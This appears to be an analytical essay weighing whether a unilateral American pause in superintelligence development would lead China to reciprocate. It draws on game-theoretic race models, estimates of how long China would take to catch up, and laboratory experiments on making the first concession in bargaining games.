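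The follower's threshold also depends on how bad losing would be. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the threshold falls to a C of 0.80. A leader that wants the follower to stop too might therefore benefit from persuading it that coming second would be tolerable, perhaps by promising to share the benefits. Greater certainty about the technology raises the threshold, from 1.57 to 3.56 if σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

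### A pause that can still win

In this example, a leader that pauses while its follower races still builds superintelligence first 56 percent of the time. The pause modelled by Roussel and colleagues is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a unilateral suspension. They describe it as a temporary halt that maximises safety, and they assume that greater safety slows development.

Suppose instead that the leader stopped completely and could no longer win. The follower would then be certain to win, and if it raced, the risk of catastrophe would be 15 percent. The risk would be the same if both raced, because in this model it depends only on how careful the winner is. However large C is, by stopping the leader would give up its own chance of a safe win, worth 0.62 on average, without making anyone safer. So the model supports careful development by the leader alone, but not a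 complete halt while a rival keeps racing.

A complete halt could still change the follower's behaviour. With no rival left, the follower would have no reason to cut corners when building superintelligence. In the model, this eliminates the danger because full care always works. The result is less reassuring if researchers don't yet know how to align a superintelligence, however slowly they work.

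### Whether one racer is as dangerous as two

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, is more pessimistic about acting alone. In its model, two equal countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first.

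A country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose coming first is worth 10 more than coming second and x is 0.3. A country then gains 2 by accelerating. If c is 1, both countries accelerate. If c is 4, each holds back if it is at least 50 percent sure that the other will, and if c is 8, 25 percent is enough.

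But in this model, a country never holds back if it expects its rival to accelerate, however large c is. One accelerating country is enough to bring on the whole cost, so the other might as well compete for the prize. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a careful leader might win, and then there would be no catastrophe.

The disagreement is about how much danger a second racer adds. If a second racer adds none, a state that holds back alone protects nobody unless its rival responds. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one, which would give stopping alone some value. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser of a race might still build its own superintelligence, in which case a careful winner would provide less protection than their formulas imply.

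Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and if steady development is more beneficial in the meantime than rushing. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. A state that stops first therefore has some leverage, because it can resume, but only if it can tell whether its rival has kept racing. The model also suggests that a rival is more likely to follow an early stop than one made when AGI seems months away.

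### Which game are they playing?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay, notes that the argument "if we don't build it, they will" describes a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes the comparison. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also dispute it in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that a technology powerful enough to bring military dominance would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, would be disastrous if it escaped control, and would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their fellow citizens. If governments understand this, each would prefer that nobody built it, and they are in an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

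They illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table appears to swap the 2 and the 0, but with the payoffs their text describes, a state should hold back if it sees a more than 11 percent chance that its rival will too. They conclude from this that verification need not be perfect.

They also give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States abstains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. By the same reasoning, the United States would abstain only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would abstain too. So the trust a government needs could be 11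 percent or 90 percent, depending on which of their examples is used.

Others think governments would race even if they knew the danger. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both understand the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a one-shot model of the United States and China and finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but that the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

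Game theory can't settle whether one state's stop would change the other's choice, because the person who builds the model chooses the payoffs. To know which model fits, we would need to know how American and Chinese leaders rank the outcomes. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that twenty-eight countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments founded afterwards. Most of this evidence is from the United States and its allies, and the polls are American, so we learn little from it about the Chinese leaders who would have to respond to an American stop.

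American conduct also doesn't fit a high estimate of the danger. In the example above, a leader that put C above 0.70 would already have slowed down. If American policymakers thought that losing control meant extinction, they would surely put C higher than that. Perhaps they think superintelligence is far away, or that the risk from racing is much lower than 15 percent. If both governments put the risk at 5 percent, the follower's threshold for answering a pause would rise from 1.57 to 2.23.

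### What the rival learns from a stop

In the models so far, each state knows how the other ranks the outcomes. In reality, each has to guess. If the leader can reverse its stop next month, then before giving up its own programme, the follower will want to know whether the leader's government is likely to keep to the stop.

A stop could provide this information if it were a costly signal, one that an actor with other intentions would lose too much by sending. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) credit James Fearon with the basic logic of such signals in international relations. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) applied it to states that mistrust each other. He concluded that trustworthy states can reassure one another if they are willing to take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy states are.

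How much a stop reassures the follower depends on how likely an untrustworthy leader is to stop too. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the leader is trustworthy, meaning that it would honour joint restraint, and will cooperate only if that chance rises above 50 percent. If trustworthy leaders stop 80 percent of the time and untrustworthy ones 10 percent, then out of 100 such leaders, 32 of the 40 trustworthy ones stop and so do 6 of the 60 untrustworthy ones. The chance that a leader that stops is trustworthy is then 32 in 38, or 84 percent, so the follower cooperates. If untrustworthy leaders stop 60 percent of the time, 36 of them stop, and the chance rises only to 32 in 68, or 47 percent, so the follower does not cooperate.

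With the first set of numbers, trust in a leader that carries on falls to 0.13, because only 8 of the 62 leaders that carry on are trustworthy.

The size of the first step matters too. In Kydd's model, as Yoder and Haynes describe it, two states meet twice, with different stakes each time. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, and these two payoffs are reversed for a hostile state. Both types get −1 if the other state exploits them and 0 if neither cooperates. If the stakes in the first meeting are too low, a hostile state will cooperate to exploit the other side later, and if they are too high, a benign state won't risk cooperating.

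Offensive realists, who believe that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that any real act falls between these extremes. Kydd's model implies that such an act always exists, however little the states trust each other, but the range of suitable stakes can be very narrow. These payoffs imply that if each state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other is benign, the first meeting's stakes can be anywhere from 0.8 to 4 times the second's. If each thinks the chance is 10 percent, the first meeting's stakes must be between 0.20 and 0.25 times the second's. States with little trust should therefore start with a small step, not a complete halt to advanced AI development. People who played this game in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory experiment cooperated less often than Kydd's model predicts.

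A government's signal may also be short-lived. These models treat a state as a single actor with fixed preferences, but Roussel and colleagues note that American parties compete for the presidency every four years. Even if a president convinces Beijing that he is acting in good faith, Beijing still doesn't know whether his successor will.

### Signalling intent and signalling danger

A leader might stop purely because it fears its own technology. In the example based on Roussel and colleagues, any leader that puts C above 0.70 stops, whether or not it cares about cooperation. If trustworthy and untrustworthy leaders stop equally often, a follower whose trust was 0.4 should leave it at 0.4, because it has learned almost nothing about whether the leader would reciprocate restraint.

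But the follower may have learned from the leader's pause that the technology is dangerous. Roussel and colleagues can't show this in their model, because both states know C from the start, but their numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the follower thinks C is either 0.5 or 2.5 and gives 2.5 a 40 percent chance. Its average estimate of 1.3 is below its threshold of 1.57, so it races even if the leader pauses. Suppose also that the leader does the most advanced research and knows the true figure. If the follower takes the leader's pause as proof that C is 2.5, it pauses too.

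The follower wouldn't need to trust the leader's goodwill. A leader that pauses out of fear has no reason to resume while the fear lasts, so a pause made out of self-interest may be more dependable than one made as a friendly gesture.

The leader also has a reason to bluff. If C is really 0.5 and both states race, the leader's average payoff is 0.55. If its own pause frightened the follower into pausing too, it would get 0.73. If the follower wasn't fooled, the leader would lose very little by bluffing, because a careful leader still wins more than half the time. A follower that understands this will want evidence it can examine for itself, such as the results of the experiments that alarmed the leader.

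The follower might also learn that superintelligence is within reach. Arbel and Tokson made a similar point about OpenAI's release of o1, which showed competitors that its approach worked. If a leader announces that it has stopped because it was close to building something it couldn't control, the follower may become more afraid of the technology and more certain that it can be built. In the example, a follower that puts C at 2.5 would respond to a pause by pausing too if σ were 0.2. If the announcement also lowered σ to 0.1, the follower's threshold would rise to 3.56 and it would keep racing.

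## Estimates of how long a leading state could stop before being overtaken

Even if an American halt changed nothing in China, the United States could resume before China caught up. How long it could wait depends on where Chinese progress comes from. Suppose American models are six months ahead. If Chinese companies could make the same discoveries without help, they would catch up in about six months. If they mostly copy American work, they would slow down as they ran out of things to copy, and the United States could wait longer.

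The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, expects the second outcome. In August 2026, its *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Its reasons were that Chinese companies use algorithms that Americans discovered and practise distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Both figures are the group's judgements.

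### How copying stretches a lead

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan builds a mathematical model around these judgements. A follower progresses at a speed of a + δG, where:

- a is the progress it makes each month through its own research.
- G is the gap in capability between it and the leader.
- δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion.

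Let u be δG/a at the moment the leader halts, so that u compares what the follower gains from diffusion with what it gains from its own research. While the leader stands still, the gap shrinks and diffusion adds less each month. The follower draws level after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ

months. Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace was G/(a + δG) months behind. Dividing T* by this lead gives

T*/lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

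Without diffusion, the ratio of halt length to lead is 1, so a six-month lead allows a six-month halt. The ratio rises with u. A six-month lead allows a twelve-month halt when the ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. At that value, the follower gets 3.9 units of progress from diffusion for every unit from its own research, so diffusion supplies about 80 percent of its progress.

In this case, δ is about 13 percent a month. If the follower's own research produces one unit of progress a month, the follower is about 29 units behind and advancing at 4.9 units a month when the leader halts. Six months later, it has closed 69 percent of the gap, but its speed has dropped to 2.2 units a month. It takes another six months to close the remaining 31 percent, and by then its speed has fallen to one unit a month.

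Gan took the twelve-month estimate from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to the 80 percent figure for China's dependence on American work. The model therefore can't be used to confirm that the United States could stop for a year before being overtaken. In the model, for the United States to have that year, 94 percent of China's progress would have to depend on American work if the lead is four months, and 58 percent if it is eight. A fuller version, in which research speeds up as models improve and computing power grows, gives 81 percent for a six-month lead.

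### How far behind China is

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of this index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months.

More recent figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This comparison overlaps with the one between countries because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI put the open models' lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the first part of 2026. The lag is longer in some fields. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model at cyber tasks in October 2026, GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six or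 seven months earlier. In a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

These figures are consistent with a lead of four to eight months, but the estimate depends on the test used. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on one benchmark, open models still hadn't matched OpenAI's o1 eleven months after its release. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which reached the level of o1's preview version after 4.3 months. It also warns that benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass a threshold early by luck.

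Most of these figures also measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, which may differ from how long China needs to match today's best American model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. But both scored 51 on the index it used, and Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models.

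American companies kept developing AI while these lags arose. The lags are therefore estimates of the American lead, and do not directly measure how fast China would progress after a halt.

### How much China copies

Some of what China learns from American companies is public. Arbel and Tokson point out that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, which Meta had released openly. Meta, in turn, reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's methods.

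Chinese companies also take what American companies try to protect. Arbel and Tokson cite a report by Anthropic that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own on the answers. DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project wrote in an earlier post that companies also learn a lot by reading each other's papers, talking to each other's models and hiring each other's researchers, and that this keeps the leading companies in both countries within about a year of each other.

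This evidence shows that diffusion is common, but not that it supplies 80 percent of Chinese progress. Nobody seems to have measured the share. The essay *America First* points out that Chinese laboratories are only months behind despite having less computing power, and that they have pioneered techniques that American laboratories now use.

The follower in Gan's model does very little research of its own. At the same level of capability and on the same date, it would advance at 13 percent of the leader's speed, which requires only 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. By rough estimates, China has much more than that. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, or 20 percent of the American total. Scott Alexander's estimate of a tenfold American advantage would put China at 10 percent.

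Gan reports how catch-up time changes if the follower does more of its own research and the lead stays at six months. The computing power figures in the table follow from Gan's assumption that a country needs four times as much computing power to double its research speed.

| Follower's computing power, relative to the leader's | Share of its progress from diffusion | Time to catch up with a halted leader |
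|---|---|---|
| 1.7 percent | 81 percent | 12.0 months |
| 7 percent | 61 percent | 9.1 months |
| 18 percent | 41 percent | 7.6 months |
| 50 percent | none | 6.0 months |
| 100 percent | none | 4.4 months |

With a tenth to a fifth of American computing power, China would catch up in roughly seven to nine months. An estimate of a year therefore looks optimistic, unless Chinese companies get much less out of their chips than American companies do or can't combine them, and at present they may not be able to. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. At that ratio, DeepSeek would take about nine months to catch up.

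A government that saw a chance to overtake the leader might pool its chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China puts 10 percent of the world's computing power into a single project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. China would then have at least half as much computing power as the leader, and according to the table, a leader six months ahead could stop for no more than six months before being overtaken.

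American policy affects these ratios. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the United States allowed sales of advanced chips to China, the ratio would drop to about two. Better security would also delay a follower. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

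### What a year would be worth

Gan also simulates how a halt would affect the chance of catastrophe. The simulation begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from the first point to the second in 18 months. The danger each month grows with how capable the models are and how fast they improve, and falls as researchers learn more about safety. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

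The results depend heavily on what happens after the first country reaches the final level. In the main version, the danger from both countries ends at that point, perhaps because the winner intervenes to stop the other's project. In the alternative, the loser continues until it finishes too.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both run on |
|---|---|---|
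| Both race | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29 percent | 94 percent |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71 percent | 96 percent |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27 percent | – |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7 percent | 79 percent |

In the first column, a lone pause does nearly as well as a mutual one of the same length because the leader resumes just as the follower catches up, then finishes first and cuts short the follower's riskier project. If finishing first doesn't let the leader stop that project, most of the benefit disappears, because a careful American programme followed by a careless Chinese one would still probably end in catastrophe. The 94 percent would fall to 62 percent if the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and to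 47 percent if it kept its own slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress. This strengthens the case for sharing safety research.

The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer than a lone one. By the end of a twelve-month lone pause, the leader has used up its lead and has no time left to react to a surprise. In Gan's wider analysis, even an agreement can last only for a limited time, because growing computing power makes it easier to break away in secret.

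Most of the benefit of a lone pause comes from safety research rather than delay. By Gan's equations, a twelve-month halt at the start postpones the leader's finish by only about five months, because computing power doubles every six months during the halt and the leader then does in about 11 months the work that would have taken 18. During the halt, the leader moves the computing power it had used for capability research into safety research. By the same equations, a year of this reduces the danger of every later AI model by nearly 90 percent.

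If the leader instead devotes all its computing power to customers, the chance of catastrophe is 71 percent, not much lower than in a race. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal for enforcing a pause would require companies to do this. The group regards the proposal as a stopgap and would add a minimum for safety research if regulators could distinguish it from capabilities research.

These percentages describe what Gan calls a scenario and are not forecasts. They come partly from an example in which the AI Futures Project assumed a 75 percent risk for an unrestrained American programme. If the whole process takes 36 months, pausing alone leaves a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 87 percent in a race. The assumption about safety research matters even more, because nobody knows whether a year of research would remove 90 percent of the danger or almost none.

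The timing of restraint also matters. The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow development late, when AI is most dangerous and most useful for safety research, by limiting the risk each company may take per month. In Gan's simulation, a limit of this kind lowers the risk from American AI alone but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader just when the follower can catch up with equally dangerous systems.

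### What China might do after an American halt

These simulations assume that the follower carries on as before. A halt might instead prompt China to speed up and take the lead, to relax, or to slow down because it had less to copy.

A follower can take the lead even from a company that never stopped, as OpenAI did from Google by building on the transformer, which Google invented. China might pool its chips to catch up, as it does in the AI Futures Project's scenario. A Chinese agency might also steal the leader's best model on the day of the halt, which would leave China with no gap to close.

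But a leader that is overtaken during a halt could still finish first. In Gan's main example, a follower that passes the halted leader has nobody left to copy and advances at 13 percent of the speed the leader could reach. The leader could halt for three years and still reach the final level first, about 40 months after the halt began. By then the follower would have been ahead for two years, and finishing first would help the leader little if the follower could use its temporary lead to win a war or cripple American data centres.

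There is less evidence that China would relax. The AI Futures Project thinks that China might do the same because it also wants AI development to be safe, which could lead to an agreement. Alexander suggests that American caution might strengthen officials in Beijing who favour safety. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is based on a case in which China responded this way.

Alexander's own account of Chinese strategy gives some reason to doubt them. In his view, most Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence and are content to stay a year or two behind in models while they put AI into factories, robots and weapons. They also plan to spend ten years catching up in chip production. Leaders who think this way aren't racing towards superintelligence, so an American halt would give them little reason to relax and none to abandon their work on chips.

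The best-supported reason to expect China to slow down is that it would have no new American models to copy. Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power should give a lead of one to two years, yet the measured gap is usually well under one year. Copying could explain the difference, but so could good Chinese engineering. China could still learn from American models already in use and papers already published, which is why the follower in Gan's model slows down gradually.

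In the model, the gap shrinks from the first day of the halt, but the AI Futures Project mentions one way that slowing down might leave the United States with a larger lead. If the United States raced with weak security, China might steal the most powerful systems almost as soon as they arrived. Slowing AI development while rushing to improve security might make that theft less likely.

### A pause that expires

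Critics of a lone halt argue that the United States could stop for only some months, or with luck a few years, before having to choose between racing again and falling behind. They also argue that researchers can't count on making AI safe in that time, because they don't know what they still have to discover.

The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that if China doesn't regulate its own companies, American restraint would gain "at most a year or so", whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. It still favours going first if China won't cooperate, because the year might be enough to reduce the risk substantially, China might become more willing to negotiate, and the United States would have practised the methods that an agreement needs. It argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, but this assumes that the US government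 would notice in time.

A country can use its lead only once, so it also has to decide when to stop. The members of the AI Futures Project all want strong restraint once AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strong restraint would do much good today. Stopping too early might use up the lead on systems that were never going to be dangerous. But a government that waits for the right moment may fail to recognise it, or may no longer be willing to act.

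*America First* suggests that action by the United States alone to halt AI development might be "nearly as effective" as global action, and much faster to arrange. If Chinese companies depend on American models, slowing the American companies would slow everyone without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, supported mostly by a few social media posts, and calls for measurements of how much of each foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones.

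Gan's model allows a rough test of the claim. Suppose the United States halts permanently when AI first automates machine-learning engineering. With the fitted numbers, China would draw level after a year and reach the final level alone about four years after the halt. Without the halt, the United States would have reached that level after 18 months, so one country's decision would cause a delay of two and a half years. If China has 18 percent of American computing power and copies less, as in the third row of the table on catch-up times, it would finish after about two and a half years, and the delay would be only about one year. In both cases the halt would slow the whole world, but China would finish first. In the model, China learns about safety half as fast as the United States does at full speed, so after four years it would know somewhat more about safety than the United States would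 after racing for 18 months, and after two and a half years somewhat less.

The essay describes a milder policy, in which American companies would withhold new capabilities from the public while continuing to make progress internally, so that foreign companies have less to copy and the United States keeps its lead. This would avoid the problem of the lead running out, but it would also leave the most advanced and least understood systems running inside American companies, which are the systems a halt is meant to prevent.

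## Experiments on making the first concession

Estimates of catch-up time mostly assume that China would ignore an American halt. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have run related experiments on how people respond when an opponent makes the first concession. The participants are usually students playing for small sums, so the results can't predict what China would do. But they show that an opponent's response depends heavily on how the first side makes its concession.

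### Osgood's plan

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method of making first concessions in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step and carries it out on schedule. It invites the other side to respond in kind but doesn't demand a response, and it keeps its ability to retaliate. The Basel Peace Office's *Escalation or Reconciliation for Ukraine* (2022) explains that the steps get larger if the other side responds.

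Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, which presents President Kennedy's 1963 overture to Moscow as a case of the method. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports some of Osgood's examples, such as withdrawing from some foreign bases or making the American early-warning system work in both directions to show that the United States did not intend to strike first. That article's working definition of a good initiative is one that "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side".

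These steps were peripheral to the arms race. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay from the same debate, distinguishes such initiatives from unilateral disarmament, which goes much further. Halting all advanced AI development would be closer to disarmament. A first step in Osgood's sense might be to suspend one kind of training run for three months, let outsiders verify the suspension, and invite China to do the same.

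The terms of a stop matter as well as its size. In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 3, joint restraint 2 and a mutual race 1, a government could choose among three designs:

- **An unconditional stop** continues whatever the rival does. A self-interested rival gets 3 by racing and 2 by stopping, so it races.
- **A stop withdrawn if unanswered** ends after one round if the rival keeps racing. Over ten rounds, a rival that always races gets 3 once and 1 nine times, or 12 in total. A rival that always stops gets 20.
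- **A conditional offer** takes effect only if the rival accepts. The rival gets 2 by accepting and 1 by refusing, and the state making the offer never has to stop alone.

GRIT is a cautious version of a stop withdrawn if unanswered, while agreement first relies on a conditional offer.

### Testing GRIT in the laboratory

In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested whether GRIT works when it leaves the side that goes first open to exploitation. He had 96 people play a game against a simulated opponent. In the first block of ten rounds, the opponent cooperated half the time. In the second block, it kept doing this with a control group, but with the other participants it announced a conciliatory strategy and followed it, sometimes retaliating. In the last block, it always cooperated with everyone.

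Participants who faced the GRIT strategy cooperated more than the control group, whether they chose before the opponent, at the same time or afterwards. Those who chose afterwards could exploit the opponent without risk in that round. In the control group they cooperated less than the other participants, but GRIT increased their cooperation too.

In the last block, both groups faced an opponent that always cooperated, and participants who had already seen the announced steps and the retaliation still cooperated more. A sudden, unexplained change to full cooperation therefore got a weaker response than the same behaviour after a period of GRIT. But the control group had earlier faced an erratic opponent, so the experiment doesn't show that GRIT works better than consistently copying the other side's last move.

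A first mover that never retaliates may do much worse. In *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (Shure, Meeker and Hansford, 1965), participants exploited a pacifist opponent. This is the main laboratory evidence against an unconditional stop. It is consistent with Lindskold's result, because his participants had learned that their opponent was willing to retaliate.

It is less clear how long that lesson lasts. In another experiment, an opponent first retaliated against participants who penalised it, then sent honest promises to cooperate. Participants who had suffered retaliation as severe as their own penalties cooperated more at first than those who had suffered milder retaliation. The difference soon disappeared, presumably because the opponent never punished anyone who exploited its promises. Promises from an opponent that had not retaliated at all worked about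 as well as promises from one that had retaliated in full, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that a state must first show its strength.

Pairs of real players also seem to do best when they mix openness with firmness. Santa Barbara (1972), a doctoral thesis that compared data from several games, found that pairs who reached a high level of cooperation used "cautious trust", which combined cooperative signals with firmness. The players chose this strategy themselves, however, so those already inclined to cooperate may have been more likely to adopt it.

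### When a small step says too little

Osgood's advice to start small can conflict with the theory of costly signals, since a hostile state could also make a very small concession without losing much. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model of such signals with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates.

As in the model, each pair of players met twice, benign players did best if both cooperated, and hostile players did best by exploiting their partner. The best result in the second meeting paid $1. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes in the first meeting ranged from one fifth of those in the second to twice as much.

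When the first meeting's stakes were a fifth of the second's, benign players made less than 60 percent of all cooperative moves, so cooperating revealed little about a player's type. When the first meeting's stakes were twice the second's, benign players made nearly 85 percent of cooperative moves, but few players were willing to risk cooperating. Two benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second meeting when the first meeting's stakes had been moderate, as Kydd's model predicts.

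Even then they usually failed, with a success rate that peaked at just over 40 percent when averaged over all levels of trust. When a partner had a two-thirds chance of being benign, the rate peaked at 54 percent. When the chance was one-third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time at medium stakes, so initial distrust was a bigger obstacle than the model implies.

Many players were too pessimistic. Even when cooperating at the first meeting would have earned them more on average, benign players refused 43 percent of the time. In one such situation, a player could expect 91 cents over the two meetings by cooperating at the first, and 65 cents by refusing. Players who refused were also worse at judging their partners. They guessed a partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for players who cooperated, and their trust rose less when a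 partner cooperated.

If governments are similarly suspicious, Beijing may dismiss an American concession even when it is good evidence of American intentions. But the players in each pair chose at the same time, whereas a rival could see a public halt before deciding how to respond.

### Moving first for money

Economists use the sequential prisoner's dilemma to isolate the effect of moving first. One player chooses whether to cooperate, and the other sees that choice before responding. The second player always earns more by defecting, so a purely selfish player would defect even if the first had cooperated.

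Many people do respond to a first concession with one of their own. Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran the game in Britain and the United States and found that the first player's choice affected cooperation more than anything else they studied. They concluded that people were reciprocating and not just being generous to everyone. But cooperation declined as participants played more games, and people reciprocated less when it cost them more.

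Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, recruited Americans online, and 106 of them completed eight versions of the game. Participants said what they would do as first player and how they would respond to each choice as second player. On average, their responses as second player divided as follows:

- 38 percent cooperated only if the first player did.
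- 45 percent always defected.
- 12 percent always cooperated.
- 5 percent did the opposite of the first player.

A first player who cooperated had a 50 percent chance of getting cooperation in return, compared with 17 percent for one who defected. Cooperating first therefore switched the other player's choice from defecting to cooperating about a third of the time, after subtracting the few people who cooperated only if the first player defected.

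Whether this made cooperating first worthwhile depended on how bad mutual defection was. The last two rows of this table, for two of the eight games, are calculated from the average response rates above.

| Payoff in tokens (100 tokens = $1) | Mutual defection is costly | Mutual defection is tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Each player, if both cooperate | 500 | 500 |
| Each player, if both defect | 200 | 400 |
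| A player who cooperates and is exploited | 90 | 180 |
| A player who exploits the other | 600 | 600 |
| Average for a first player who cooperates | 295 | 340 |
| Average for a first player who defects | 268 | 434 |

Cooperating first leaves a player better off in one game and worse off in the other, even though the chance of a good response is the same in both. This agrees with the game models, in which a leader has more reason to stop first if it thinks a race would be disastrous.

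Second players' willingness to cooperate conditionally also depended on how much they could gain by defecting. Conditional cooperation was most common, at 48 percent, in a game where defecting against a cooperative first player gained the second player 100 tokens and cost the first player 460. It was least common, at 27 percent, in a game where defecting gained the second player 300 tokens and cost the first player 320. Only 26 percent of participants used the same strategy as second player in all eight games, with half of them always defecting and half always cooperating conditionally.

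Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, repeated the experiment with students in Nottingham and found almost the same range, from 28 to 48 percent. They then ran a laboratory study with 64 games to learn why people reciprocate. Among the second players, 12 percent always took the larger payoff for themselves and 6 percent always answered cooperation with cooperation. Most of the others varied their responses with the payoffs. The study found statistically significant evidence of concern for the other player's earnings in 66 percent of all second players.

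This motive probably wouldn't operate between governments. American and Chinese leaders may care very little about each other's payoffs, and some would count a rival's loss as a gain. If a rival's halt let a country win a decisive military advantage, the temptation to defect would also be far greater than 300 tokens. But if leaders are in an assurance game because they fear losing control of their own AI, they could reciprocate out of self-interest alone. The sequential prisoner's dilemma doesn't test for that.

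Repeated games are a closer comparison, because a player who defects now may lose future cooperation. Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players took turns with ones in which they moved at the same time. When the incentives to cooperate were moderate, taking turns increased cooperation by about 40 percentage points among experienced players. It made little difference when the incentives were very weak, because nearly everyone defected anyway, or when they were very strong, because nearly everyone cooperated anyway.

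Moving first therefore helps most when both players would benefit from cooperating but each is unsure of the other. These conditions fit an undecided rival better than one determined to win. Repeated play also stops encouraging cooperation near the end of a game. Experiments that observe the final round suggest that most cooperation in these games is strategic, and some players who cooperate in earlier rounds defect in the last one. A government that expects the next AI system to settle the race might see itself as playing the final round.

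### Leading by example in groups

A lone halt would affect more than just one rival country, and economists study this kind of group situation with public-goods games. Each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. The group earns the most if everyone contributes all their money, but each member earns the most by keeping their own and sharing in what the others contribute.

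*Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Levati and co-authors, 2007) tested what happens when one group member contributes before the rest. Groups with such a leader contributed more than groups in which everyone chose at once, and contributions rose further when the leader could exclude members. It made no significant difference whether one person led throughout or members took turns. In this and similar experiments, followers respond to the leader's contribution but systematically contribute less than the leader.

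When groups could decide for themselves whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to install one, even though groups with leaders did much better. In other groups, the experimenters had appointed the leader. No one can appoint the United States to stop first, and its allies and rivals may all prefer to let another country make the sacrifice.

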